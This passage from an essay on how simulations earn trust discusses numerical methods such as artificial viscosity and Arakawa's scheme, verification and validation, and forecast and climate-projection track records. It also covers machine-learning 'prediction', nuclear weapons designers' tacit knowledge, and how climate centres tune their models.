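average of u² = (average of u)² + (Δx²/12)(du/dx)²

The last piece has the same form as q. They interpret it as momentum that the fluid carries back and forth across the cell's edges even when no net mass crosses, so that something like q belongs in any equation for cell averages. This helps explain why the formula works. But the coefficient from the averaging is well below the 2 that users normally choose, and the derivation doesn't support Landshoff's term. Modellers had also trusted the technique for decades before anyone offered this argument.

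### Arakawa's scheme

In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips ran the first simulation of the general circulation of the atmosphere. It produced recognisable winds and weather systems for about a month of simulated time. Then the flow broke up and its energy rose sharply. Shorter time steps did not fix the problem, and in 1959 Phillips traced it to how a grid represents short waves.

When two waves interact, the program multiplies them, and the product contains a shorter wave. Two waves that are each three cells long produce one that is 1.5 cells long. A grid has only one value per cell, which is too few to represent such a wave. If j counts the cells, then

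cos(2πj/1.5) = cos(2πj/3)

for every whole number j, so on the grid the new wave is indistinguishable from another three-cell wave. This error is known as aliasing. It can feed energy back into the waves that produced it, and as they grow, they interact more strongly.

Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, found a way to stop the growth without removing the aliasing. The paper deals with a fluid that flows in two dimensions and cannot be compressed. Its equation is

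∂ζ/∂t = J(ζ, ψ)

where ζ is the vorticity, or local spin, and ψ is the stream function, whose contours show the direction of flow. J describes how the flow carries spin from place to place. In the exact equation, without friction, two averages over the whole region never change: the kinetic energy and the square of the vorticity, or enstrophy. On a grid, both can drift.

Calculus allows three ways of writing J. With subscripts for rates of change in the x and y directions, they are

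J₁ = ζ_x ψ_y − ζ_y ψ_x

J₂ = (ζψ_y)_x − (ζψ_x)_y

J₃ = (ψζ_x)_y − (ψζ_y)_x

These are equal for smooth functions, but they give different results once differences between neighbouring cells replace the rates of change. J₂ then conserves energy but not enstrophy, and J₃ does the reverse. J₁ conserves neither, but its enstrophy error cancels that of J₂, and its energy error cancels that of J₃. Arakawa's scheme is the average of all three, so it conserves both quantities.

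Conserving both energy and enstrophy limits how much energy can reach the short waves, where a grid is least accurate. For a given amount of energy, a shorter wave has more enstrophy, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of its length. Suppose all the energy starts in waves 20 cells long. Waves four cells long have 20 to 25 times as much enstrophy for the same energy, depending on how it is calculated on the grid. They can never hold more than about 5% of the total energy, because a larger share would require more enstrophy than the flow has. Aliasing still puts energy in the wrong waves, but it can no longer make the total energy grow.

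The real atmosphere has three dimensions and friction, and it doesn't conserve enstrophy. The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* reports that some colleagues objected to the scheme on these grounds, and that Arakawa replied that he had no special attachment to the conservation law. He had presented the idea at conferences from 1962, and many modellers in the small field were using it before the 1966 article appeared. Assuming enstrophy conservation is a milder falsehood than adding artificial viscosity, since the scheme is faithful to its idealised equation and the mismatch is between that equation and the real atmosphere.

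Dubinkina and Frank compared versions of Arakawa's scheme that conserve energy, enstrophy or both, and found that they produce different long-run statistics for the same flow. These statistics can't all be right, so a program may remain stable for simulated centuries and still get the average weather wrong.

Modellers also use fictions to join simulations at different scales. To study how a crack spreads through silicon, researchers simulated the atoms at its tip with quantum mechanics and the surrounding crystal with simpler rules for the forces. Atoms at the edge of the quantum region would have been missing bonds, so the researchers bonded them to "silogen" atoms, which have some properties of silicon and some of hydrogen but do not exist in nature. Winsberg treats both silogen atoms and artificial viscosity as fictional parts of models that are not fictions as a whole.

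### What numerical tests can establish

The most common test is convergence. If a program's error is C(Δx)^p, where Δx is the cell width and C and p are constants, halving the cell width divides the error by 2^p. Suppose three runs, with the cell width halved each time, give peak pressures of 10.8, 10.4 and 10.2. The change between runs halves, so p is 1 and the results are converging to 10.0. The modeller can work this out without knowing the true solution, and can also compare p with the method's theoretical value.

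A program can pass this test and still be wrong. Kimoto and Chernoff, in *Convergence Properties of Finite-Difference Hydrodynamics Schemes in the Presence of Shocks*, tested two similar programs with the same kind of artificial viscosity. One calculated the gas's internal energy, as astrophysical programs commonly did, and the other its total energy. When the first program simulated a smooth wave steepening into a shock, the differences between successive runs fell at the expected rate as the cells shrank, and nothing looked unstable. But the total energy, which should have stayed constant, settled at a value wrong by about 0.4% of the wave's initial energy. In a second problem, the same program was converging on a shock speed about 0.2% too low.

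The error depends on both the cell width and the steepness of the shock, and a shock gets steeper as the cells get smaller, so the error need not vanish. The total-energy program converged on the right answer, as a mathematical theorem guarantees for stable, convergent programs that conserve the right quantities exactly. Kimoto and Chernoff suspected that many users of internal-energy programs had never noticed the error. It is small enough to be harmless for many purposes, but a modeller who relied on convergence alone would not detect it.

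Benchmark solutions, which are cases with known exact answers, can expose this kind of mistake, but exact answers exist mostly for simple cases. A standard benchmark is the Sod shock tube, in which a barrier between high- and low-pressure gas suddenly disappears. Kadowaki surveyed six influential programs for simulating galaxy formation, released between 2000 and 2015, and found published shock-tube results for all of them.

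The method of manufactured solutions gets round the shortage of exact answers by changing the equation. Kadowaki gives the example

u_x u_y − u_xx = 0

where u_xx is the rate of change of u_x in the x direction. The tester picks any convenient function, such as u = x² + y², and puts it into the left-hand side. The result is (2x)(2y) − 2, or 4xy − 2, and not zero. So the chosen function is not a solution of the original equation, but it is an exact solution of

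u_x u_y − u_xx = 4xy − 2

The tester runs the program on this new equation and checks whether the error shrinks at the expected rate. Because the tester can choose almost any smooth function, the method can test every term in the program and is very good at finding coding mistakes.

The method is much less useful for shocks, where modellers depend on artificial viscosity, because the standard version needs smooth functions. An extended version allows jumps, but the grid has to follow them exactly, which is hopeless for flows such as two fluids mixing turbulently. Kadowaki adds that success on the altered equation doesn't strictly guarantee success on the original, because the added term introduces its own errors.

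### Credentials and new programs

Winsberg argues that techniques such as artificial viscosity carry their own credentials. The idea comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote that experiments "have a life of their own", meaning partly that experimental results and methods can remain stable while the theories around them change. For example, people kept trusting microscopes through several changes in the theory of light. Winsberg thinks modelling techniques earn trust in much the same way, as they become part of a field's tradition over a long period. This would explain how modellers can reasonably rely on a formula they know to be false and on results they cannot fully compare with observation.

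The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that such credentials can sound as if a technique justified itself just by being used. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado make a related point against philosophers who hold that we can trust a simulation's results because we trust the experts and well-founded mathematics behind it. They say we trust someone's arithmetic because that person has shown some ability to follow the rules, not because we trust the rules themselves. A new program likewise needs evidence of its own, since it may combine familiar methods in a way that nobody has tested.

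Kimoto and Chernoff's result strongly supports them. Both programs used the same well-regarded artificial viscosity, but only one converged on the right answer. A user could not have known which one from the technique's reputation, because the difference came from how the rest of each program handled energy.

A long-used technique can also have a serious flaw. Many galaxy simulations represent gas as particles that move with the flow. In 2007 a group that included the makers of several leading programs compared methods on the "blob" test, in which a dense ball of gas sits in a supersonic wind. The wind should tear the ball apart and mix it into the surrounding gas. Programs with a fixed grid generally showed this, but the traditional particle programs tended to hold the ball together. Kadowaki notes that specialists had known of mixing problems since the 1990s, but none of the papers introducing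 the surveyed programs before 2008 included a dedicated test for the instabilities involved. After the comparison, such tests became standard, and modellers redesigned the particle methods to pass them.

Winsberg's account can accommodate these cases if credentials are specific and can be lost. He has himself written that simulation results "are not automatically reliable". A long record with artificial viscosity tells the builder of a new program that it usually gets shock speeds right, and that walls and uneven grids need special attention. This makes testing quicker and better aimed, but the builder still has to do it. (How modellers use their own judgement in tuning, and whether a good success rate can justify trust by itself, are separate questions.)

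### Whether the two checks can be separated

If a new program needs its own evidence, it helps to know whether verification (the mathematical check) can be finished before validation (the comparison with the world). Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that the two answer different questions. They say that verification is pure mathematics once the required accuracy is set, and that a model solved on paper needs validation just as much as a simulation does. They conclude that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems.

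Winsberg replies that modellers of complex systems can't settle the mathematical question separately. Their mathematical arguments are too weak, so they judge the equations and the numerical method together, by whether the output matches known facts. Frigg and Reiss accept this as a description of practice but still think the questions are worth separating. When a simulation fails, the modeller needs to know whether to repair the calculation or the equations. When it succeeds, a mistake in one may be cancelling a mistake in the other, and the two may no longer cancel in a case for which there are no data.

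Artificial viscosity makes the line between the questions harder to draw. Verification compares a program with the model's equations, but these could be the equations for the real gas or the equations with q added. Noh's overheated gas beside the wall is a numerical error if the equations leave out q, but a fault in the model if they include it. Noh took the second view, because the exact solution of the equations with q already contains the excess heat. The verification question is as mathematical as Frigg and Reiss say, but only after someone has chosen the equations.

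Kadowaki distinguishes and rejects two claims that people in the debate tend to conflate: that modellers can always keep the checks apart, and that they must do so to get trustworthy results. If only the second were true, the most complex simulations would be untrustworthy. Manufactured solutions work poorly at shocks, which counts against the first claim. Against the second, Kadowaki cites the blob test, where modellers used physics to diagnose a numerical fault. They recognised that the particle methods were producing a false surface tension, and this suggested remedies.

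That example shows that mixing the checks can be productive, but separate checks are still needed. Astronomers' observations would be unlikely to reveal a 0.2% error in the shock speed. Kimoto and Chernoff found it by adding up the energy and comparing the program with an exact solution. Modellers have good reason to run such checks wherever they can, even if the checks cover only part of what the program does.

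Frigg and Reiss concede that simulation adds a new difficulty in finding out why a model disagrees with the data. If the model can be solved on paper and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be at fault. In a simulation, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm or both, and the modeller sees only their combined effect. This is a version of a problem described by the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that experiments test hypotheses in groups, not one at a time. Frigg and Reiss say it has no general solution.

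## What a record of correct predictions shows

A user who can't tell whether a simulation's faults lie in its equations or its code can still count how often its results turn out right. The case for relying on this count is strongest in weather forecasting, because forecasters make predictions often and learn within days whether each one was correct.

### Forecasts checked every day

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services and publishes an evaluation of them every year. It runs its simulation of the atmosphere many times with small variations, and counts a temperature forecast as badly wrong if a score comparing all the runs with the measured temperature exceeds 5 °C. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that the share of badly wrong forecasts had fallen from about 7% to 3%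 in 20 years. The centre's three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position now miss by slightly under 150 km on average, the smallest error so far. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, forecast skill improved more in 2025 than in any other year for over a decade.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, checks its forecasts at about 120 sites and calls a temperature forecast accurate if it is within 2 °C. In the winter of 2025–26, 96% of its maximum temperature forecasts for the next day were accurate, as were 74% of those for five days ahead. It counts a wind direction forecast as accurate if it is within one point on a 16-point compass, and for spring 2026 it reported 89% accuracy for the next day and 63% for five days ahead.

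Such figures depend partly on how hard the weather was to predict. To allow for this, Haiden and colleagues compare the current system with forecasts from an older version that stays the same from year to year. Relative to that version, cyclone position errors have been roughly constant for several years, so the record low is partly due to a season of more predictable cyclones. The results also depend on what the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF does not have the best two-day forecasts of low-level tropical winds when each forecasting centre checks against its own reconstruction of the weather, partly because that test can favour smoother forecasts. ECMWF has the smallest overall error when the centres use direct observations instead.

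The program behind the record also keeps changing. In November 2024 ECMWF replaced its method of representing the model's own uncertainty and made many other changes. The upgrade improved the main score for the set of runs in 73% of the centre's comparisons, but results in the tropics were mixed. After the launch, staff noticed that individual runs sometimes produced rather extreme scenarios. The previous version's record was good evidence about the new version because most of the program stayed the same, but it couldn't have shown a side effect of the changes.

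### How many successes are enough

Suppose a simulation gives the right answer with probability r on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. To rule out a reliability below r with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough successes to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r

The 95% describes the test, which a simulation less reliable than r would pass at most one time in 20. For a reliability of 95%, the test takes the 59 trials mentioned earlier for SLOSH. Higher reliabilities take many more trials, and the time needed depends on how often trials occur. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count five hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season, which gives a rough rate for the last column.

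| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a day | Time at five trials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 2 months | 12 years |
| 99% | 299 | 10 months | 60 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 8 years | 599 years |

A single failure raises the first figure from 59 trials to 93, and two failures raise it to 124.

The rule assumes independent trials, and forecasts seldom are. The Met Office's 120 sites produce more than 10,000 comparisons in a season, but one misplaced weather front can spoil dozens of them at once. If the errors at any two sites had a correlation of just 0.1, the 120 sites would reveal about as much about a day's success rate as

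120 / (1 + 119 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent ones. Several forecasts of the same hurricane overlap in the same way.

The trials must also be representative of the uses people care about. ECMWF's temperature forecasts are badly wrong about twice as often in winter as in summer, so a tester who looked only at summer forecasts would expect too much of the system in January.

### Half a century of warming projections

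It takes thirty years to check a projection of thirty years of warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (published online in December 2019), compared 17 projections of global average temperature with the temperatures observed after they were published, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The study used projections rather than simulations of past temperatures because modellers sometimes tune their programs to match past temperatures.

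Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection can fail because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly, even if the model responds correctly to emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming for a given forcing, which is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated

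implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF the change in forcing from human activity in watts per square metre, and 3.7 the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. (The team did not rerun the old models with actual emissions. It adjusted the comparison using the published results.)

The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. The scenario's forcing grew about 27% faster than the actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed roughly a fifth too much for its forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

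The adjustment can also make a projection look worse. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection had one of the best scores for warming over time, but it was inconsistent with observations once the team adjusted for forcing. Several models of that period left out the delay caused by the oceans' slow uptake of heat, which made them too sensitive. They also included only carbon dioxide's influence, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors offset each other.

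Fourteen out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds. Hansen's teams produced five of the projections, and all 17 concern the same planet warming once, so they are far from 17 independent trials. "Consistent" is also a lenient standard when the uncertainty is wide. For example, the projection in the IPCC's 2001 report counts as consistent on both measures, but the range for its score on the forcing measure runs from nearly perfect to slightly worse than assuming no warming.

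The early projections are still strong evidence that the models captured the processes that drive global temperature over decades, and Hausfather and colleagues limit their conclusion to those processes. In the 1970s people thought that the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have got even the direction wrong. Models without a roughly correct response to carbon dioxide would probably have failed too. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, went further and argued that the results should increase confidence that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That is reasonable for global average temperature, especially because the forcing comparison catches some of the offsetting errors. The results don't justify the same confidence in projections of rainfall in one region, or in the many projections that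 nobody can test yet.

### Why a record transfers poorly

The Bayesian rule for updating confidence shows what happens when someone uses a record to support a new purpose. Suppose a model has a good record on one job, and an evaluator is 50% confident that it is adequate for another. A model adequate for the new job would have had such a record with a probability of 95%. But the old job was not very demanding in the respects that matter for the new one, so an inadequate model would have had the same record with a probability of 90%. Then

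odds after = 1 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

and the evaluator's confidence rises from 50% to about 51%. It would take 41 separate records of this kind, each independent of the others, to reach 90%. A longer record on the old job doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the evaluator surer of something that barely separates the two possibilities.

A record of correct predictions may not carry over to a new use, most simply when the quantity being predicted changes. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the winds that steer it over thousands of kilometres, while its strength depends heavily on what happens near its core. According to *New Publication*, a notice from CIRA, an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, the US National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 beat their average for the previous five years at every range, but its intensity forecasts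 suffered because several storms strengthened very quickly. ECMWF found that its machine-learned forecasting system predicts tracks substantially better than its physics-based one but tends to underpredict intensity.

A change to a model can improve its forecasts of one quantity and worsen its forecasts of another, even when the two are closely related. When ECMWF changed its treatment of moisture in 2021, its errors in total cloud cover grew. Its forecasts of sunlight improved, because changes in how thick the clouds were compensated for changes in how much sky they covered. The upgrade made the forecasts more useful for planning solar power output, but it may have made them less useful to astronomers who need clear skies.

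Skill also varies with conditions and with how far ahead the forecast is made. ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) examined four heatwaves in France. Forecasts for the coming week matched the observed temperatures well. Forecasts for the week after that captured the timing of the first three heatwaves but missed the one in August. Longer-range forecasts gave little guidance on timing but correctly suggested a warm, dry summer over much of western and central Europe. They might therefore help a reservoir manager but not someone choosing the date of an outdoor event.

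A model that has predicted well can begin to predict badly when people change how they use it, even if the model itself stays the same. Parker's example is a weather model that forecasts well until its users start it from a narrower range of observations. Accurate forecasts may also fail to meet a new user's needs. A forecast minimum of 1 °C counts as accurate by the Met Office's standard if the temperature falls to −0.5 °C, but a fruit grower who relied on it could lose the blossom to frost.

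Tuning also weakens a record, and keeping only the versions that worked has the same effect, even if the modeller adjusts none of them. Suppose someone tries 1,000 versions of a surge model, none better than a coin toss at predicting whether a storm exceeded a danger level. If the versions guess independently, there is about a 62% chance that at least one is right about all ten storms in a past record. That version would still be no better than a coin toss on an eleventh storm. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the modeller discarded, but published results often omit this number.

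### Reliability without seeing inside

Durán and Formanek (2018) hold that users can trust a simulation without seeing how it works, a view they named computational reliabilism. They adapt a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, which says that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For instance, people can know things by sight without understanding how eyes work.

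Durán and Formanek count the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations as one of four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The other three are verification and validation, checks on whether a result holds when the model is changed, and expert knowledge.

Reliabilism has a long-standing difficulty called the generality problem. Any particular result belongs to many types of process, and each has its own success rate. A forecast of Friday's wind direction in Leeds is a Met Office forecast, a wind forecast, a five-day forecast and perhaps a forecast made during a storm. Parker's idea of a context of use helps, because it implies that the evaluator should pick the type that matches how people will use the result. But a more exact description of that use leaves fewer past cases to count.

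Symons and Horner raise an objection specific to software, that a program's success on tested paths may reveal little about untested ones because software errors are not spread randomly through a program. A small change in the input can send the calculation down a different branch, and a mistake on that branch may affect nothing else. Engineers therefore can't assume that a program will behave similarly between tested inputs, as they usually can for a steel beam between tested loads.

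The objection doesn't defeat the counting rule when testers draw their cases at random from actual use, because the test then measures how often users run into errors, however those errors are arranged in the code. But the objection is strong when the use changes. Suppose a surge program always fails on a branch that handles a certain type of floodgate, and one storm in 1,000 reaches that branch. The program is 99.9% reliable and has about a 74% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If engineers then build more of those gates along the coast and one storm in five reaches the branch, the program's reliability drops to 80%, even though its code hasn't changed.

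Alvarado (2025) objects that a success rate doesn't show how a system fails, and this matters in practice. Two forecasting systems might both be right 97% of the time. If one fails on scattered ordinary days and the other during heatwaves, a hospital planning its staffing should strongly prefer the first. Knowing how a system fails also helps people correct for its errors. ECMWF's model has tended to overestimate the wind on nights when cold air settles near the ground. To lower the figure on those nights, a forecaster needs to know about this pattern, not just the average wind error.

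Durán and Formanek can reply that their evidence already includes past failures and the judgement of experts who understand those failures. The reply is fair, but it makes their theory less simple, because users who must study when and why a simulation fails need to know something about how it works, even if they can never follow every step.

### Whether machine-learning models predict at all

The problems of tuning and transfer both arise in machine learning, where developers fit nearly the whole model to data. Machine learning researchers usually call every output of such a model a "prediction". Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask whether these outputs are predictions in the stricter sense that philosophers use. In that sense, a theory that yields a fact predicts it only if nobody constructed the theory to yield that fact. Otherwise, the theory accommodates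 the fact. Many philosophers think that successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

Their main example is a neural network they trained to recognise breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured its performance by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen cancerous image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.98 on slides it had not been trained on from the same hospital, and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

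Pizzochero and Ratti argue that even the correct answers on unseen slides from the first hospital are accommodations, because training selects a network that fits the patterns in the training images, and new slides from the same hospital contain the same patterns. Images from the second hospital are a mixed case, because they show the same signs of cancer but different staining.

To measure the mixture of accommodation and prediction, the paper calculates how far each new image lies from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely unlike). With the ten nearest images, the median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. Distances were similarly low, with a median of 0.17, when a large protein model correctly filled in hidden parts of proteins added to a database about five years after the model's training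 data ended. The paper concludes that most successes of machine-learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that the answers most like predictions are also the most likely to be wrong.

The distances are weaker evidence than the argument about patterns. The network determines which images count as close together, so if it fails to detect a difference that matters, it will place an unfamiliar image among familiar ones. Unseen slides from the first hospital lay almost as far from the training images as slides from the second hospital did. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as a further sign of accommodation, but it could also mean that their measure hardly detects the change in staining. The higher distances for wrong answers are more useful in practice because they give users a rough warning of where the network is likely to fail, which is part of what Alvarado asks for.

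Whether philosophers call the network's successes predictions matters little to a hospital that will keep preparing its slides in the same way. Unseen slides from that hospital are a sample of the intended use, so testing the network on enough of them can establish how reliable it is there. The distinction becomes important when another hospital wants to use the network. A network that had learned to rely on the first hospital's staining would also have done well on the first test, but probably badly on the second. The 0.94 on the second test is therefore better evidence that the network has learned something about cancer than the 0.98 on the first. Pizzochero and Ratti likewise hold that success on shifted data is what should raise confidence in a model.

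They also explain why their argument doesn't make every scientific prediction an accommodation. Einstein chose general relativity partly for principles that did not come from fitting data, and those principles helped determine what the theory implied about starlight. Physics-based simulations rest partly on such principles and partly on fitted data. In SLOSH, conservation of mass would hold on any coast, but the wind-drag coefficient was fitted to 43 past hurricanes. The more a result depends on that coefficient, the more its users need to know whether the next hurricane resembles those 43.

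## Studies of modellers at work

Modellers had to choose which past hurricanes to use to set the wind-drag coefficient in SLOSH, and they decided that one value would do for every coast. Anyone who builds or runs a simulation makes many such decisions, and manuals explain only some of them. Tacit expertise is the unwritten, and perhaps unwritable, skill of building, tuning and interpreting a simulation. It is usually compared to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which children learn by trying.

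If results depend on this kind of skill, evidence about a program is incomplete without evidence about its users. Researchers have looked for that evidence through interviews, fieldwork and surveys, and by giving several teams the same problem.

### Weapons designers and their codes

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. A version also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The interviews covered only unclassified matters, but the designers could discuss how they worked and how far they trusted their simulation programs, which they call codes.

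The codes rest on well-established physics, but the designers said the codes leave out major pieces of it. One designer thought they accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Boosting is particularly hard to calculate. In boosting, gas injected into a fission bomb undergoes fusion as the bomb begins to detonate, which speeds up the chain reaction. If the boost is too weak, the fission bomb may fail to set off the main stage of a hydrogen bomb. Boosting is also hard to study in a laboratory, because the fusion starts only when a nuclear explosion is already under way.

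Designers therefore adjusted their codes to fit past test explosions, and they would not use a new code until it reproduced those tests. They thought a prediction of the energy released was pretty good if the measured figure came within 25% of it. Even a close match left them unsure why the code had worked, because the energy released is a single total for everything that happened in a very short time. One designer pointed out that several different models could account for the same total. Each might be fine in some conditions and completely wrong in others. They also couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them, because a bomb with instruments inside wouldn't work.

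They used judgement to deal with the remaining uncertainty. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for what an ageing component or a change in temperature would do to a weapon. One tried to put all this into a classified textbook and found it impossible because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to about 70, so a few retirements could matter. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, in *Simulation and its Discontents*, describes the same anxiety about retirements in other disciplines, where the senior colleagues about to leave were the ones who could repair a faulty program from the ground up.

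MacKenzie and Spinardi are wary of the designers' testimony. Some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are under threat have a reason to say that nobody else can do them. These designers had also worked mostly on compact weapons with narrow margins, and cruder ones leave more room for error.

The sociologists therefore looked at history as well. If the essential skills can't be written down, a new laboratory should struggle even when it has the old one's documents. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the records of Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and its first hydrogen bomb released less than a tenth of the expected energy. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, which could explain the failures just as well. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi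 accept that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. The history also covers all the work of making a bomb, and simulation is only one part of that. The interviews are still better evidence about simulation, even though the designers had a stake in what they said.

While nuclear testing continued, an explosion could show that a designer was wrong. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. A veteran of that period recalled that people began to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". American testing ended in 1992. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson reports that designers at Livermore later expressed great confidence in the weapons, partly because the codes agreed with laboratory experiments and partly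 because the designers agreed with one another. The experiments can contradict the codes, though none is a full test of a weapon. Agreement among designers is weaker evidence, because younger designers learn their judgement from older ones and could learn the same mistakes.

### Who doubts a model most

The recollection about young designers fits a more general claim that MacKenzie developed from research on missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people who make a technology tend to doubt it because they know its weaknesses. People far away from it, or committed to a rival, doubt it because they distrust the institutions behind it. The most confident people are those in between, who use the technology or support the programme but never see the problems its makers deal with every day. On a graph of doubt against distance from the technology, they occupy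 the dip in the middle, which gives the claim its name.

Some climate scientists talk like MacKenzie's makers. Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that the more people know about models, the less they trust them. But the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, observed them at work, and found that this pattern often did not hold. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she argues that makers and users are hard to separate in this field, because many groups contribute to a climate model and each uses parts that others built. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings.

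Some of her examples come from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Meteorologists there who wanted to check the models against observations complained that the developers had a "fortress mentality". One group of modellers joked about having a button that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their output. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes both passages as evidence that modellers prefer their models to the facts. The complaint is reasonable evidence of a problem between two groups at one centre, though it comes from only one of them. The joke is hardly evidence at all, because it shows that the modellers knew the data conflicted with their output.

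The blog's other example was a disagreement over temperatures in the tropics. Models showed the air high above the surface warming faster than the surface, while observations at the time showed the reverse. According to a US government report, errors in the observations were the more likely explanation. In the comments, the climate modeller Isaac Held gave a reason, separate from any attachment to a model, for suspecting the observations. When the tropics warm during an El Niño, the upper air does warm more than the surface, as basic theory predicts, and models reproduce this without any tuning. The modellers were therefore being asked to give up an expectation that had already passed a test. Held still called the disagreement a real tension, and the El Niño evidence did not prove that the observations were wrong. But outsiders could examine that evidence instead of relying on the modellers'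 confidence.

### How climate centres tune their models

A survey can show how common a practice is, which interviews and fieldwork can't. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of 23 climate modelling centres, with one answer from each. All but one said they adjusted parameters to give the model desired properties. The respondents were at a meeting about tuning, so they may have been more willing than others to defend it, but the 23 centres included most of the major groups.

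The modelling centres' main target was the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. About 70% of the centres called this balance decisive. An imbalance of 1 watt per square metre, out of about 340 arriving, typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts. Observations of clouds are therefore too imprecise to settle the model's temperature, so modellers adjust the model's clouds until the balance is right.

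Modellers often adjust the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, the simulated atmosphere holds less ice cloud, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. The modeller looks for a speed at which the two are close enough. Adjusting other parameters could have the same effect, with different side effects on rainfall or winds, and modellers rely on experience to choose among them. Hourdin and colleagues say that much of the know-how belongs to a limited number of people who have worked with a particular model for a long time.

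The centres disagreed about whether to use the warming of the twentieth century as a target. About 35% rated it very important or decisive, and 30% would not consider it at all. To see why this matters, take the approximation that Hourdin and colleagues give for warming under a gradually increasing forcing:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here F is the forcing, κ measures how efficiently the deep ocean takes up heat, and λ, which is negative, measures how strongly the planet resists warming. Suppose two models both have a κ of 0.7. The first has a λ of −1.3 and a past forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre. The second has a λ of −0.8 and a past forcing of 1.28, because its aerosols, fine particles in the air, have a stronger cooling effect. Both give about 0.85 °C of past warming. But if carbon dioxide doubles, adding 3.7 watts per square metre, the first eventually warms by 3.7/1.3, or about 2.8 °C, and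 the second by 3.7/0.8, or about 4.6 °C. A modeller who tunes to past warming can end up with either model.

Two climate models show how much depends on modellers' decisions. A model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory warmed too little over the twentieth century. Tests after its completion showed that its makers could have got a better match by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size than observations supported. At the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015), in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century*, describe deliberately setting their model's sensitivity, its eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, to about 3 °C. Because they disclosed this, other scientists know not to count the model's good match with past warming as an independent success.

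Many groups have been less open. The fifth in a series of international climate model comparisons did not require participants to document how they had tuned. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers may see tuning as a dirty part of the job, closer to tinkering than to science, or may fear that discussing it will help people who reject climate projections. A group can also tune without adjusting a number, by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the simulated past warming looks right. It may then honestly say that it never tuned to the temperature record.

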